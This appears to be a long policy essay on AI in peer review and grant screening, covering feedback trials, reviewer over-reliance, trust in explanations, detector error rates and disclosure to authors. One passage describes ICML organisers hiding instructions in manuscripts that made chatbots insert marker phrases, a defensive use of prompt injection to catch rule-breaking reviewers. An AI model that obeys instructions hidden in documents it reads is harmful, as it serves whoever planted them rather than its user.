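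An hour after a reviewer in that group submitted her review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 could privately send her comments on it. The system prompted her to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed to passages that might already answer her questions, and suggested rewording unprofessional remarks. It didn't receive her scores, and its designers didn't want it to propose new criticisms of the paper. She could ignore the comments.

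Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The first figure leaves out reviews in the feedback group that got no comments, mostly because they were already good, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the feedback. Even if reviewers updated none of those, the rate for the whole group would be 22.4%, so the feedback prompted updates to at least 13 in every 100 reviews in that group.

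Judging whether reviewers relied on the feedback correctly is much harder. They adopted about 18% of the suggestions, but nobody recorded which were worth adopting, so leaving out the rest could reflect under-reliance or good judgment. Two researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 times. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these reviews from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result is good evidence that such revisions improve a review, but it provides little evidence about the reviewers who ignored the advice.

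One of their examples shows how checkable feedback can work. A reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that the paper seemed to include a table of Llama 2 results and asked whether that answered the question. The reviewer could check the table, and then revised the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Comments like this were rare because the system had to quote the passage that showed the reviewer's mistake, and it made no comment when it was uncertain.

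The feedback had little effect on scores or acceptance decisions. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores didn't differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. That difference isn't significant, but a rough calculation from the number of papers suggests the effect could be anywhere from zero to an increase of about three percentage points. The system commented on how reviewers expressed their criticisms, whereas AI advice that a paper's main result is wrong could affect scores far more.

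For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers from the same conference about the feedback and interviewed nine of them, with no comparison group. In the survey, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so, which is more than twice the rate in the trial. The reviewers had volunteered for a survey about the tool, so they were probably more interested in it than most reviewers.

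Those who did revise mainly added explanations or examples, or made their wording clearer. "Some language changes, but not my decisions," one wrote. Others found the feedback too generic to use. One reviewer complained that when the AI asked for more detail, it should say how to add it. Another had already explained why an extra experiment was needed, but the AI told him to ask the authors why they hadn't done it.

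More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The correlation was modest (−0.30), and Chen and colleagues interpret it as reviewers' confidence in their first judgement. That confidence may have been justified, since experienced reviewers probably write more specific comments to begin with and have less to gain from a reminder to be specific. But without knowing which suggestions were good, we can't tell whether they were right not to revise.

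### AI reviews at AAAI-26

In AAAI's experiment the following year, the AI commented on the papers themselves. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each paper received a labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review listed strengths and weaknesses in detail but didn't include a score or a recommendation. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would advance to the second phase.

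In a voluntary survey, 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed that it had. These figures may not be typical or accurate, because the survey drew only about 1,400 responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000, and people are poor judges of what influenced them. If they are, the AI reviews changed someone's mind about many papers, though a changed evaluation isn't necessarily a sign of over-reliance.

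Every paper in the main track that reached full review got an AI review, so there is no comparison group, and nobody can say how many papers the conference would have treated differently without the AI reviews. If AAAI had withheld the AI review from a random tenth of the papers, it could have detected a change of about three percentage points in the acceptance rate. Verma points out that the pilot also doesn't cover reviewers' own use of AI. Some of the human reviews may have contained AI advice.

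The survey suggests where reviewers need to be careful. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own and more likely to dwell on minor issues. Their most common written complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Reviewers therefore need to check such a review point by point rather than trust or distrust it as a whole. Several respondents found the reviews so long that just reading them was extra work.

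A reviewer also has to remember that the AI may have missed errors. Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into papers from the previous year's conference and had the system review them. It caught 63.9% of the 783 errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt without the system's separate stages. The system caught only 44.8% of errors about a paper's significance. An explanation attached to each criticism can help a reviewer reject a false one, but it can't alert her to an error the AI review doesn't mention. It therefore won't correct her if she takes a clean review as evidence that the paper is sound.

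None of this shows whether seeing an AI's score changes the score a reviewer gives. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, who found that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. This fits with other tests, in which several AI reviewers were lenient. But the reviewers in the study chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous anyway. They also got help with their own reviews, which could affect them differently from a score the conference shows to everyone.

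### When should reviewers see the advice?

The timing of advice can matter as much as its wording. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The 199 participants chose a healthier ingredient for a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. All three groups also got explanations, and together they followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who saw the suggestion and explanation straight away.

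Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. A journal that chose a design by asking reviewers which they preferred could easily end up with the one that protects authors least.

The simplest way to apply this to peer review is to have reviewers record their own judgement first. ICLR did this in effect, since nobody got feedback until an hour after submitting a review. But many reviewers considered their work finished by then. "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again," one told Chen and colleagues. Consistent with this, reviewers in the trial who submitted early were more likely to update their reviews than those who submitted near the deadline, though early reviewers may also be more conscientious. The "la Caixa" Foundation's checkers, by contrast,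 always know about the flag before they form a judgement.

Reviewers who have committed to a score may also cling to it even when the AI's advice is good. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) examines a similar problem with a randomised trial. Some reviewers scored a paper whose animated figure appeared to be frozen. The researchers then blamed a technical error, showed them the working figure and let them revise their scores. If these reviewers had clung to their first impression, their revised scores would have been lower than those of reviewers who saw the working figure from the start, but the trial found no significant evidence of this. This is mildly reassuring, but reviewers may find it easier to change a score because of a technical fault than because a machine disagreed with them.

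A different approach is to show explanations only in some cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from earlier findings that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without examining it closely. It proposes giving supporting explanations when a person's trust in the AI is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce under-reliance more than it would increase over-reliance. For a journal, this would mean showing the reasons for a flag mainly to editors who are about to dismiss it. An author might reasonably object that editors would then see the case against her mainly when they were about to decide in her favor.

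Bansal and colleagues tested a more even-handed kind of explanation. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. As the researchers had hoped, people agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases. But their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Similarly, a reviewer who sees the case for and against a paper may become less sure of the AI's verdict without getting any closer to the correct one.

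## Do explanations make authors and applicants trust a decision, and should they?

Unlike editors, who can override a recommendation, authors can only accept or contest the decision, and their choice depends partly on how much they trust the journal. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) distinguishes trust, a person's subjective confidence in a system, from trustworthiness, a property of the system itself. Trust is warranted if the system is trustworthy. An explanation can increase an author's confidence in a screening model without improving the model.

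Suppose a journal rejects 100 papers on a model's advice, 80 of them rightly and 20 wrongly. It could send the authors a letter with no reasons, a fluent letter in general terms, or a letter with specific reasons that they can check. These invented figures show how many would accept the decision as fair:

| | No reasons | Fluent, general letter | Specific, checkable letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejected authors who accept the decision | 32 of 80 | 48 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
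| Wrongly rejected authors who accept it | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| All authors who accept it | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The two letters that give reasons would score equally in a satisfaction survey. But the fluent letter persuades four more wrongly rejected authors to give up, while the specific one alerts four more to the mistake. Real journals seldom know which of their rejections were wrong, so they could usually fill in only the bottom row. Most studies of trust have the same limitation.

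### A promise that authors couldn't check

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors submitting to its 2026 conference require that their reviewers use no language model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors did so for 29.4% of main-track papers, even though they then had to follow the same rule when reviewing for the conference.

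Many of them didn't get the AI-free reviews they asked for. The AI-text detector Pangram classed only 50.6% of a sample of their reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers whose reviewers could use AI in limited ways. Detectors make mistakes, but in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the respondents who had been barred from using AI for their reviews also admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught.

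To catch reviewers who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the manuscripts that told a chatbot to include two randomly chosen phrases in its output. Around 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban contained both phrases, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by offending reviewers. The presence of both phrases is strong evidence against those reviewers. But an author who heard only the 1.5% figure might conclude that nearly everyone else complied, which the survey contradicts.

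Authors' trust in the ban was therefore partly unwarranted, though the decisions weren't necessarily worse. The conference took a random tenth of the papers whose authors had allowed limited AI use and moved them to the stricter policy. It accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the rest, with almost identical average scores. Since many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment can't show what would happen if none of them used AI. Some papers may also have gained and others lost without changing the averages.

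### What researchers say about AI in review

In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), 57% of respondents agreed that they would be unhappy if reviewers used AI to write their reports on a manuscript the respondent had co-authored, and 42% agreed when AI only "augmented" the reports. News Ghana attributes both figures to the Frontiers survey of 1,645 researchers, but they appear to be IOP's, since IOP gives the count behind the first (195 of 345) and Frontiers' own announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), includes neither.

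The sample is also much smaller than the misattribution suggests. IOP Publishing invited 30,570 people who had recently reviewed or written for its journals, and 348 replied, just over 1%. Men made up 81% of respondents. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

The wording probably mattered too, because both statements began "I would be unhappy if" and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. When IOP Publishing instead asked whether AI tools could add value to reports and help improve manuscripts, 49% agreed and 24% disagreed.

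The 57% and the 32% who had used AI in their own reviewing could be entirely different people, since the two groups add up to only 89%. Any researchers in both groups aren't necessarily hypocrites, because the most common use was polishing a finished review, which is different from having AI write one.

Machine-learning researchers are divided about official AI reviews. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found that 56% opposed them and 44% supported them. In the ICML survey of July 2026, 53.9% of 1,457 respondents favoured piloting labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. The higher support in 2026 doesn't show that opinion has shifted, because people may accept a pilot without wanting a permanent system. The most popular option was a service that authors could choose for their own papers (31.7%), while 22.2% wanted AI reviews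 for every submission.

Authors who had received an AI review at the AAAI conference were quite positive about it. Biswas and colleagues found that respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine qualities, and that authors favoured them more strongly than committee members did. But the authors were volunteers, and they judged the quality of the reviews, not whether they trusted the conference's decisions. None of these surveys was designed for grant applicants, who may feel differently about software that affects their income.

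### The result can matter more than the reasons

People judge a process partly by whether it gave them what they wanted. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) compares how authors, other reviewers and the people overseeing the reviewers rated the quality of the same conference reviews. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers, while the other two groups' ratings showed no strong trend. If the favourable reviews had simply been better, those groups should have preferred them too.

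This may have helped the AI reviews at AAAI, which contained no verdict for a rejected author to resent. It can't be the whole explanation, because authors of accepted papers also rated the AI reviews more thorough.

*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making (2020)* reports a similar effect for algorithmic decisions. Participants' fairness ratings depended more on whether the result favoured them than on being told that the algorithm's error rates were very biased between groups. People who expected to fail and did gave the lowest ratings. A journal therefore can't use complaints from rejected authors, or the lack of complaints from accepted ones, to judge whether its screening is fair.

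An explanation can also reduce trust by giving people something to object to. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants had strong opinions about which facts a lender's system should consider. Many approved of automation because it applied the same rules to everyone, while others thought such decisions lacked humanity. If an author learns that a short reference list lowered her score, she may trust the journal less and would be justified in doing so.

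The style of an explanation seems to matter less than one might expect. In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues compared several styles of explanation for decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. Style affected people's sense of how just the decisions were, but mainly when the same person saw more than one style. When people saw only one, differences between the cases hid any effect of style. An author normally gets one explanation of one decision, so the single-style result is probably the better guide.

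Even a reason that contains no information can be persuasive. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a photocopier to copy either five or twenty pages. For five pages, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and 94% when given a real one. For twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than no reason (24% each), while the real one persuaded 42%.

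A rejection matters far more to an author than a wait at a photocopier, so she will probably read the reasons carefully. But padding can still sway researchers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a 2022 machine-learning conference in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that had been lengthened without adding information. Producing long reviews with an AI system takes very little effort.

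A limited search found no experiment that gave authors different explanations of the same AI-influenced decision, and it didn't cover grant applicants, so the closest substitute is studies of credit and similar decisions. The effect of a favourable result probably carries over, since it also appears in authors' ratings of reviews. Results about particular explanations are less likely to carry over, because a loan applicant usually can't tell whether the lender's criteria are sensible, while an author knows her own paper and will notice if a letter misdescribes it. But if the letter leaves out the software's part in the decision, she is in much the same position as the loan applicant, because nothing in her paper would reveal the omission.

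### How closely does explainability go with trust?

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much its users trusted it. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the main text. "Weak" is the better description, since explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared).

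The studies' results also differed far more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from their spread suggests that the correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. Atf and Lewis focused mainly on AI that doesn't generate text, so the correlation for AI-written reviews could fall outside that range.

A correlation like this doesn't establish that explanations create trust. When the same people rate a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who already trust it may find its explanations clearer. People may also trust a system for reasons other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe an Austrian project in which people used a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. Their trust came largely from knowing that researchers rather than a company had built it, and detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference. Authors might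 similarly trust a prestigious journal's screening model because they trust the journal.

Even if explanations do create trust, the correlation doesn't show whether that trust is warranted. In the invented example, the correlation between getting a letter with reasons and accepting the decision is 0.2 both for the fluent letter that misleads wrongly rejected authors and for the specific letter that helps them. That is almost exactly the average that Atf and Lewis found.

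Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means showing people selected information to win their confidence, and "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. They recommend that designers work on making a system trustworthy, which designers can control, even if people don't trust it straight away. This advice seems right for journals too.

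### Does disclosing AI use lower trust?

Explaining an AI recommendation requires a journal to disclose that it used one, which may reduce trust in the journal. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people had less trust in individuals and organisations that disclosed AI use and seemed to regard using AI as less legitimate. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell whether or not they had already suspected AI use.

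*LLM or Human?* cites a study in which a label saying that the writer had used AI didn't change how much readers trusted the quality of the writing, but made them think the writer was less qualified and had put in less effort. An author might likewise accept every criticism in a review labelled as AI-assisted and still think less of the reviewer.

These experiments didn't involve peer review, and the AAAI authors didn't dismiss AI reviews because of the label. Still, they might have rated the same reviews even higher without the label. People who submit papers to an AI conference probably also like AI more than most researchers do, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell less among people with positive views of AI.

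Authors are sometimes right to lose trust in a journal. If they trusted it because they assumed that only people had judged their papers, disclosure corrects a false belief. If the software works well and authors distrust it anyway, the journal can publish evidence of the software's accuracy. Keeping quiet would protect the journal's reputation, but an author can't contest a score she doesn't know exists. The use of AI may also come to light anyway. The humanities grantees whose awards the US government terminated found out about ChatGPT's role only after they sued.

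Saying nothing about AI use does not prevent suspicion either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Peer review now mixes the two, and authors have little reliable information about which reviews involved AI. In IOP's survey, 42% believed they could accurately identify a report that AI had written or augmented, but the survey did not test whether they could. Some authors will therefore blame AI for a clumsy review that a person wrote.

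IOP Publishing and The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) both argue that hiding AI use threatens trust. Neither measured this, but the Replicant Effect gives the argument some support. If labels were reliable, authors would have no reason to suspect unlabelled reviews. But labelling a reviewer's AI use depends on the reviewer's honesty, and reviewers have a reason to hide it because disclosure may lose them an author's respect. A journal can label the output of its own software much more reliably, because it knows when it ran the software.

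## What should reviewers, editors, authors and applicants be told?

An author may trust a rejection letter even if it gives her nothing she could use to contest the decision. Journals and funders should therefore decide what to explain based on what the recipient can do with the information. They need one list of what to tell reviewers and editors and another for authors and applicants.

### What reviewers and editors need

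Suppose the editor at the invented journal opens a manuscript with a predicted score of 3.1 out of 10. The journal could show her this information with the score:

| What she needs to know | What the journal could tell her |
|---|---|
| The tool's task | The score predicts what reviewers would give this manuscript. It doesn't measure whether the results are correct. |
| Its training or instructions | We trained the model on this journal's reviews from the past ten years. |
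| What it processed | The title, abstract and reference list, but not the methods, results or figures. |
| Error rates on comparable submissions | In tests, we would have accepted one in eight papers that scored below 4. For qualitative studies, it was one in four. |
| The evidence for this output | The software counted 14 references. It can't give reasons for this particular score. |
| The cost of each mistake | Reviewing a weak paper wastes a few hours of two reviewers' time. Rejecting a good one can cost its author months. |
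| Her freedom to override | You may send any paper to review, whatever its score. |

The first three entries keep her from assuming that the score covers more than it does. She can't be expected to guess what it covers, since even the "la Caixa" Foundation's experienced checkers asked what criteria its models used. In *Funding by Algorithm*, the Research on Research Institute's handbook for funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) warn that staff may also end up using a model developed for biomedical proposals on the social sciences. A programme officer can object to this only if she knows what the model was developed for.

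If the tool is a language model, the editor also needs to see the instructions it was given, because a single line in them can rule out high scores before the author has replied.

The entry on evidence contains little because a classifier's output includes no reasons, and an attribution chart might mislead the recipient. A language model can attach a page number or quotation to each criticism, which the recipient can look up. The journal should present these criticisms as claims about the manuscript, not as the cause of the score.

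The last two entries are for cases where she is still unsure. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues advise funders to decide which kind of mistake matters more before they build a tool, and to stress in their guidelines that users have complete discretion. Telling users this may not be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Task 5*, its guidance on training staff, that people may defer to a system for fear that disagreeing could make them accountable or liable. A journal could reduce the pressure to defer by asking for the same short note whether an editor follows the score or overrides it.

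Publishers may tell editors that they are responsible for decisions without telling them how reliable an AI tool is. In its *AIRA Review Guide*, Frontiers describes to handling editors an AI assistant that its reviewers can question about a manuscript. Frontiers says that editors remain responsible for decisions and that the assistant shouldn't dictate outcomes, but it gives no error rates for the assistant and doesn't say where it tends to fail. Frontiers also lists signs that a reviewer may be relying too heavily on AI, including repetitive language and too many em dashes, but doesn't say how often these appear in reports that people wrote unaided. Editors who act on these signs therefore don't know how often the signs are misleading.

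### How a good detector produces so many false flags

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, and 100 of them contain manipulated images. Its image checker flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Manipulated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A third of the flags (45 of 135) are wrong. The vendor could truthfully advertise that the checker catches 90% of manipulated images or classifies 94.5% of manuscripts correctly. An editor who knew only those figures could easily conclude that a flagged author was almost certainly guilty.

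The share of flags that are right depends on three quantities:

share of flags that are right = (c × m) / (c × m + f × (1 − m))

Here m is the share of manuscripts with manipulated images, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound manuscripts that it flags. The vendor can measure c and f, but m depends on the journal's submissions. If only 20 of the 1,000 manuscripts had manipulated images, the same checker would produce 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters would be wrong. If the vendor tested it on a collection in which half the manuscripts were manipulated, only about one flag in twenty would be wrong. The journal therefore has to estimate the share of wrong flags for its own submissions.

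A single average can also hide large differences between fields, so an officer handling history proposals needs the accuracy figure for the social sciences and humanities. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses software to match proposals with members of its evaluation panels. Newman-Griffis and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the software's top five reviewers and the reviewers people chose. They report that the best version tested was 92% accurate in the life sciences and 88% in mathematics, the natural sciences and technology, but 68% in the social sciences and humanities. They attribute the gap partly to scholars who publish in books or in languages other than English, since the software compares proposals with the titles and abstracts of earlier publications.

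An error rate also needs a baseline. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe the "la Caixa" Foundation's silent run as highly accurate because only one of the 86 proposals it would have removed won a grant. But only about one application in twenty wins a grant, so removing 86 at random would have lost about four winners on average. The silent run did better than random removal, but the difference is much less impressive than 1 in 86 suggests.

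To estimate what a tool misses, someone has to examine cases it didn't flag. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend regularly assessing a sample of cases without AI and comparing the results. This works for manipulated images because an investigator can ask for the original files. For novelty, the journal can report only how often the tool agrees with reviewers, and it should call this agreement rather than accuracy.

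### What authors and applicants need

1. **That software produced a recommendation.** Without this, the other six items are no use to her. The decision letter should mention it, because people may overlook a general notice on a website. In *Transparency and safeguards*, the ICO reports that some privacy information given to job candidates wasn't specific or visible enough.
2. **At which step.** If a model screened out a proposal before peer review, perhaps no specialist has judged the science. The applicant would read a comment on its scientific weaknesses differently if she knew that.
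3. **What followed from the output.** The phrase "AI-assisted" alone doesn't tell her whether the software changed the outcome. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the ICO says that where a person makes the decision with an AI system's help, the organisation should make clear how and why that person reached it.
4. **Who decided.** She needs to know the person's role, what that person read and whether he could overrule the software. The ICO thinks a contact for the responsible team is enough, so a journal needn't name an individual.
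5. **On which published criteria.** With these she can compare the reason with the standard.
6. **What data the software used.** It may have processed the wrong file. She should also hear if any of the data came from an outside company.
7. **How to contest the decision.** She needs an address, a deadline, and an account of who will look again and what that person will consider.

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, says the person reviewing a contested decision should be qualified, see the original data, consider any new evidence and have the authority to change the outcome. The organisation has to respond within a month, or three if the case is complex. Occasional spot checks by staff don't count as this kind of review, because the affected person has to be able to start it. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviews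 change the decision, since frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system.

The list of what to tell authors omits the tool's error rate because an author can't use it to work out whether the tool was wrong about her own paper. A journal should still publish the rate so that authors can decide whether to submit there and scholarly societies can question the tool.

### Two letters about the same proposal

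An invented funder has screened out a proposal for a clinical study. This is a poor notice:

> Thank you for applying to our 2026 call. After a rigorous evaluation supported by advanced technology, we regret that we cannot fund your proposal, which did not demonstrate sufficient feasibility. Because of the large number of applications, we cannot give individual feedback. This decision is final.

An adequate notice could read:

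> We will not send your proposal to peer review, and no specialist reviewer has assessed it. A screening model compared your text with proposals from our earlier calls and placed it in the group that reviewers usually scored lowest. It flagged 120 of this year's 700 proposals. Without the flag, yours would have gone to peer review, as every eligible unflagged proposal does. Two former panel members then read your summary, aims and work plan. They knew about the flag, and either of them could have overruled it. They sent 45 of the 120 flagged proposals to peer review. They confirmed the removal of yours under criterion 3 of the call, feasibility, because you plan to recruit 400 patients in six months at a clinic that treats 150 a year (page 9). We cannot say which parts of your text led the model to flag it. The model processed the scientific sections of the file you submitted on 3 March,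 but did not receive your name, institution or CV. You can ask us for the text it processed and its output. If you think we are mistaken, you can write to the appeals office by 30 May. A panel member who took no part in this decision will read your full proposal and your reply, without seeing the flag or the earlier comments, and can send the proposal to peer review. We will answer by 20 June, before the panels meet.

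| Poor notice | Adequate notice | What the applicant gains |
|---|---|---|
| "A rigorous evaluation" | No specialist reviewer has assessed it | She doesn't mistake a screening for a peer review |
| "Advanced technology" | A model flagged the text, and without the flag it would have gone forward | She knows that the software affected the outcome, and how |
| No mention of who decided | Two former panel members, who knew about the flag and could overrule it | She can judge how independent the human check was |
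| "Did not demonstrate sufficient feasibility" | 400 patients in six months at a clinic that treats 150 a year | She can show that the reason is wrong, for example because page 11 lists five more clinics |
| No cause | The funder can't say why the model flagged the text | She doesn't take the panel members' reason for the model's |
| No mention of data | The file, the sections and what the model didn't receive | She can check whether the software lost a section |
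| "This decision is final" | A new reader, a deadline and an answer before the panels meet | She can still get her place in the competition back |

The poor notice is inadequate because it doesn't let the applicant work out what happened or identify a mistake. This is true even though it contains no false statement, assuming the funder considers its screening rigorous.

The adequate notice tells the applicant that the two panel members knew about the flag and that the new reader won't know about it. It doesn't prove that the decision was right, because the flag may have prompted the panel members to look for a fault. The timetable also matters, because if her appeal succeeds after the funder has allocated the money, she would get little more than an apology.

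### How much each step calls for

Funders that use a screening tool to remove proposals should give the full notice, because the tool can end an applicant's chances before any specialist has read her work. Some funders also let applicants opt out. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the "la Caixa" Foundation does, but they don't explain whether someone who opts out still goes to peer review, and the option is of little use to her if she doesn't.

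Authors need less explanation of reviewer matching, because they haven't received a decision yet and the journal usually can't reveal the reviewers' names. A public description of the matching process and a chance to name people with a conflict of interest are probably enough. The programme officer needs more, including the software's accuracy for the field and the publications behind each suggested match. Officers at the Swiss foundation check the software's assignments, and they can do this much better if they know where it tends to fail.

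For an integrity flag, the timing of the explanation matters more than its length. A flag for manipulated images implies misconduct, and a third of the flags in the earlier example were wrong. The journal should show the author the flagged images and let her respond before anyone decides. She may have the original files, or an innocent explanation such as a panel pasted twice by mistake. The letter should say that software found a similarity, because software can't establish that she meant to deceive.

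An AI-written review needs a label on the review itself. The author should also know whether a person checked the review's claims and whether it included a score that the editor can see but the author can't.

Poon argues in *Beyond disclosure* that such a declaration is hard to check because almost nobody sees the report it describes, whereas anyone can compare an author's declaration with the published paper. He notes that *Nature Communications* has published reviewer reports since 2016 and *Nature* since 2025, and suggests linking these reports to AI disclosure. Poon works for a preprint platform that offers authors AI reviews, so he has an interest in the outcome. His point is sound, but readers of a published report can check its criticisms much more easily than they can establish who or what wrote them.

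### Would people game the system?

An author who learned that short reference lists lower the score could add twenty references without improving the paper. This is a good reason not to publish a model's exact weights, but very few of the fourteen items reveal such details. For example, nobody can manipulate a screening model by knowing who confirmed its flag or where to send an appeal.

In *Benefits and risks*, the ICO advises organisations to be open by default, withhold only what they need to, and record their reasons. It accepts a stronger case for secrecy where the software looks for misconduct. That case applies to image checkers, because a forger who knew the exact threshold could edit an image until it passed. But a journal can keep the threshold secret and still show an accused author the two regions that match.

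The risk from cheating also depends on what happens after a model scores a submission. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think that someone could craft a nonsensical proposal to get past their models, but that it would then fail in peer review, wasting some of the reviewers' time without winning a grant. The risk is much greater if a high score leads directly to acceptance.

Applicants who learn that the models compare their text with earlier proposals may write more conventional ones, which is more worrying than cheating. Secrecy would only hide this pressure, because a model that flags unusual work would still do so. A better remedy is to let applicants appeal and to tell the checkers to look for promising exceptions.

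### Confidential submissions and trade secrets

An explanation can expose other people's work or scores. If a plagiarism checker matches a manuscript with another still under review, the editor can't send the author the overlapping passages. If only three people applied in one field, publishing the distribution of their scores would let each applicant infer a lot about the other two. The ICO notes this risk for explanations that describe how an organisation treated similar people.

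The seven items for authors mostly avoid the problem because they concern the author's own submission. Where the problem remains, the journal can combine small groups or have an independent person examine the confidential match and report whether the overlap is real. The journal should tell the author that it has withheld information and who has checked that information.

Vendors may object that explanations reveal how their products work. The ICO doesn't expect its recommended explanations to require source code or trade secrets, and it lets organisations limit details such as the weight of each feature if they document why. A journal can also measure many of the most important figures itself, such as how often the checker wrongly flags its submissions. These errors affect the journal's own work, so the journal should reject any contract that prevents it from testing the tool or publishing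 the results.

### What would it cost?

If the "la Caixa" Foundation had sent a notice like the adequate one to each of the 76 applicants it removed in 2025, writing the notices would have taken 38 hours, at half an hour each. If a quarter of the applicants had appealed, second readings of two hours each would have added another 38 hours. The removals saved 228 reviews, at three per proposal, so the extra work comes to 20 minutes per review saved. These times are guesses, but a careful review of a biomedical proposal surely takes much longer than 20 minutes.

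The ICO also argues that unclear explanations create work, because people who don't understand a decision may contest it unnecessarily. This is plausible, though the ICO cites no figures. But specific reasons could also lead to more appeals by giving people something to dispute. If those appeals uncover real mistakes, the organisation should count them as a benefit.

The objection is stronger for a journal that rejects thousands of manuscripts a year without review. Most of the rejection letter can be the same for everyone, but someone has to find at least one reason in the manuscript that the author can check. If an editor doesn't have time to do that, the journal should hesitate to say that she made the decision.

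### Comparison with two existing templates

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, developed the best-known British guidance on explaining AI decisions. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

- **rationale**, the reasons for the decision
- **responsibility**, who runs the system and whom to ask for a review
- **data**, what information went into the system and the decision
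- **fairness**, how the organisation avoids bias and whether it treated this person equitably
- **safety and performance**, how accurate and reliable the system is
- **impact**, what the system and its decisions may do to people

Each type has a part about the process (how the organisation designed and runs the system) and a part about the outcome for one person. The lists for editors and authors divide the material by reader instead, which is more practical for a journal because editors and authors need different parts of the same type. For example, both need information about data, but the editor wants to know that the model ignores methods sections and the author that it found only 14 references.

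A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes nine sections, including intended uses, uses outside the model's scope, training data and measured performance. It recommends that developers report performance for separate groups and for combinations of groups. A screening model might work well on average for early-career researchers and for authors writing in a second language, yet work badly for people who belong to both groups.

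The two lists cover fairness to groups least well. "Comparable submissions" in the editor's list should include comparisons by language and country as well as by field. The journal should publish the results, because an individual letter about one decision can't show a pattern.

Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend model cards to funders. A card would give an editor much of the information she needs about the system, but none about the manuscript or how the journal uses the model. *EvalCards* (2025) finds that neither model cards nor similar documents fully meet the needs of people reporting evaluations of general-purpose AI models. If a journal uses such a model to write reviews, the vendor's card can't cover the journal's instructions to the model or the model's error rate on the journal's papers, so the journal has to add both.

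### Evidence, law or judgement?

| Item | Closest ICO type | On a model card? | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's task | Rationale | Yes | Judgement |
| Training or instructions | Data | Training only | Evidence that both affect the output |
| What it processed | Data | Partly | Judgement |
| Error rates | Safety and performance | Yes | Evidence |
| Evidence for this output | Rationale | No | Evidence, from laboratory tasks |
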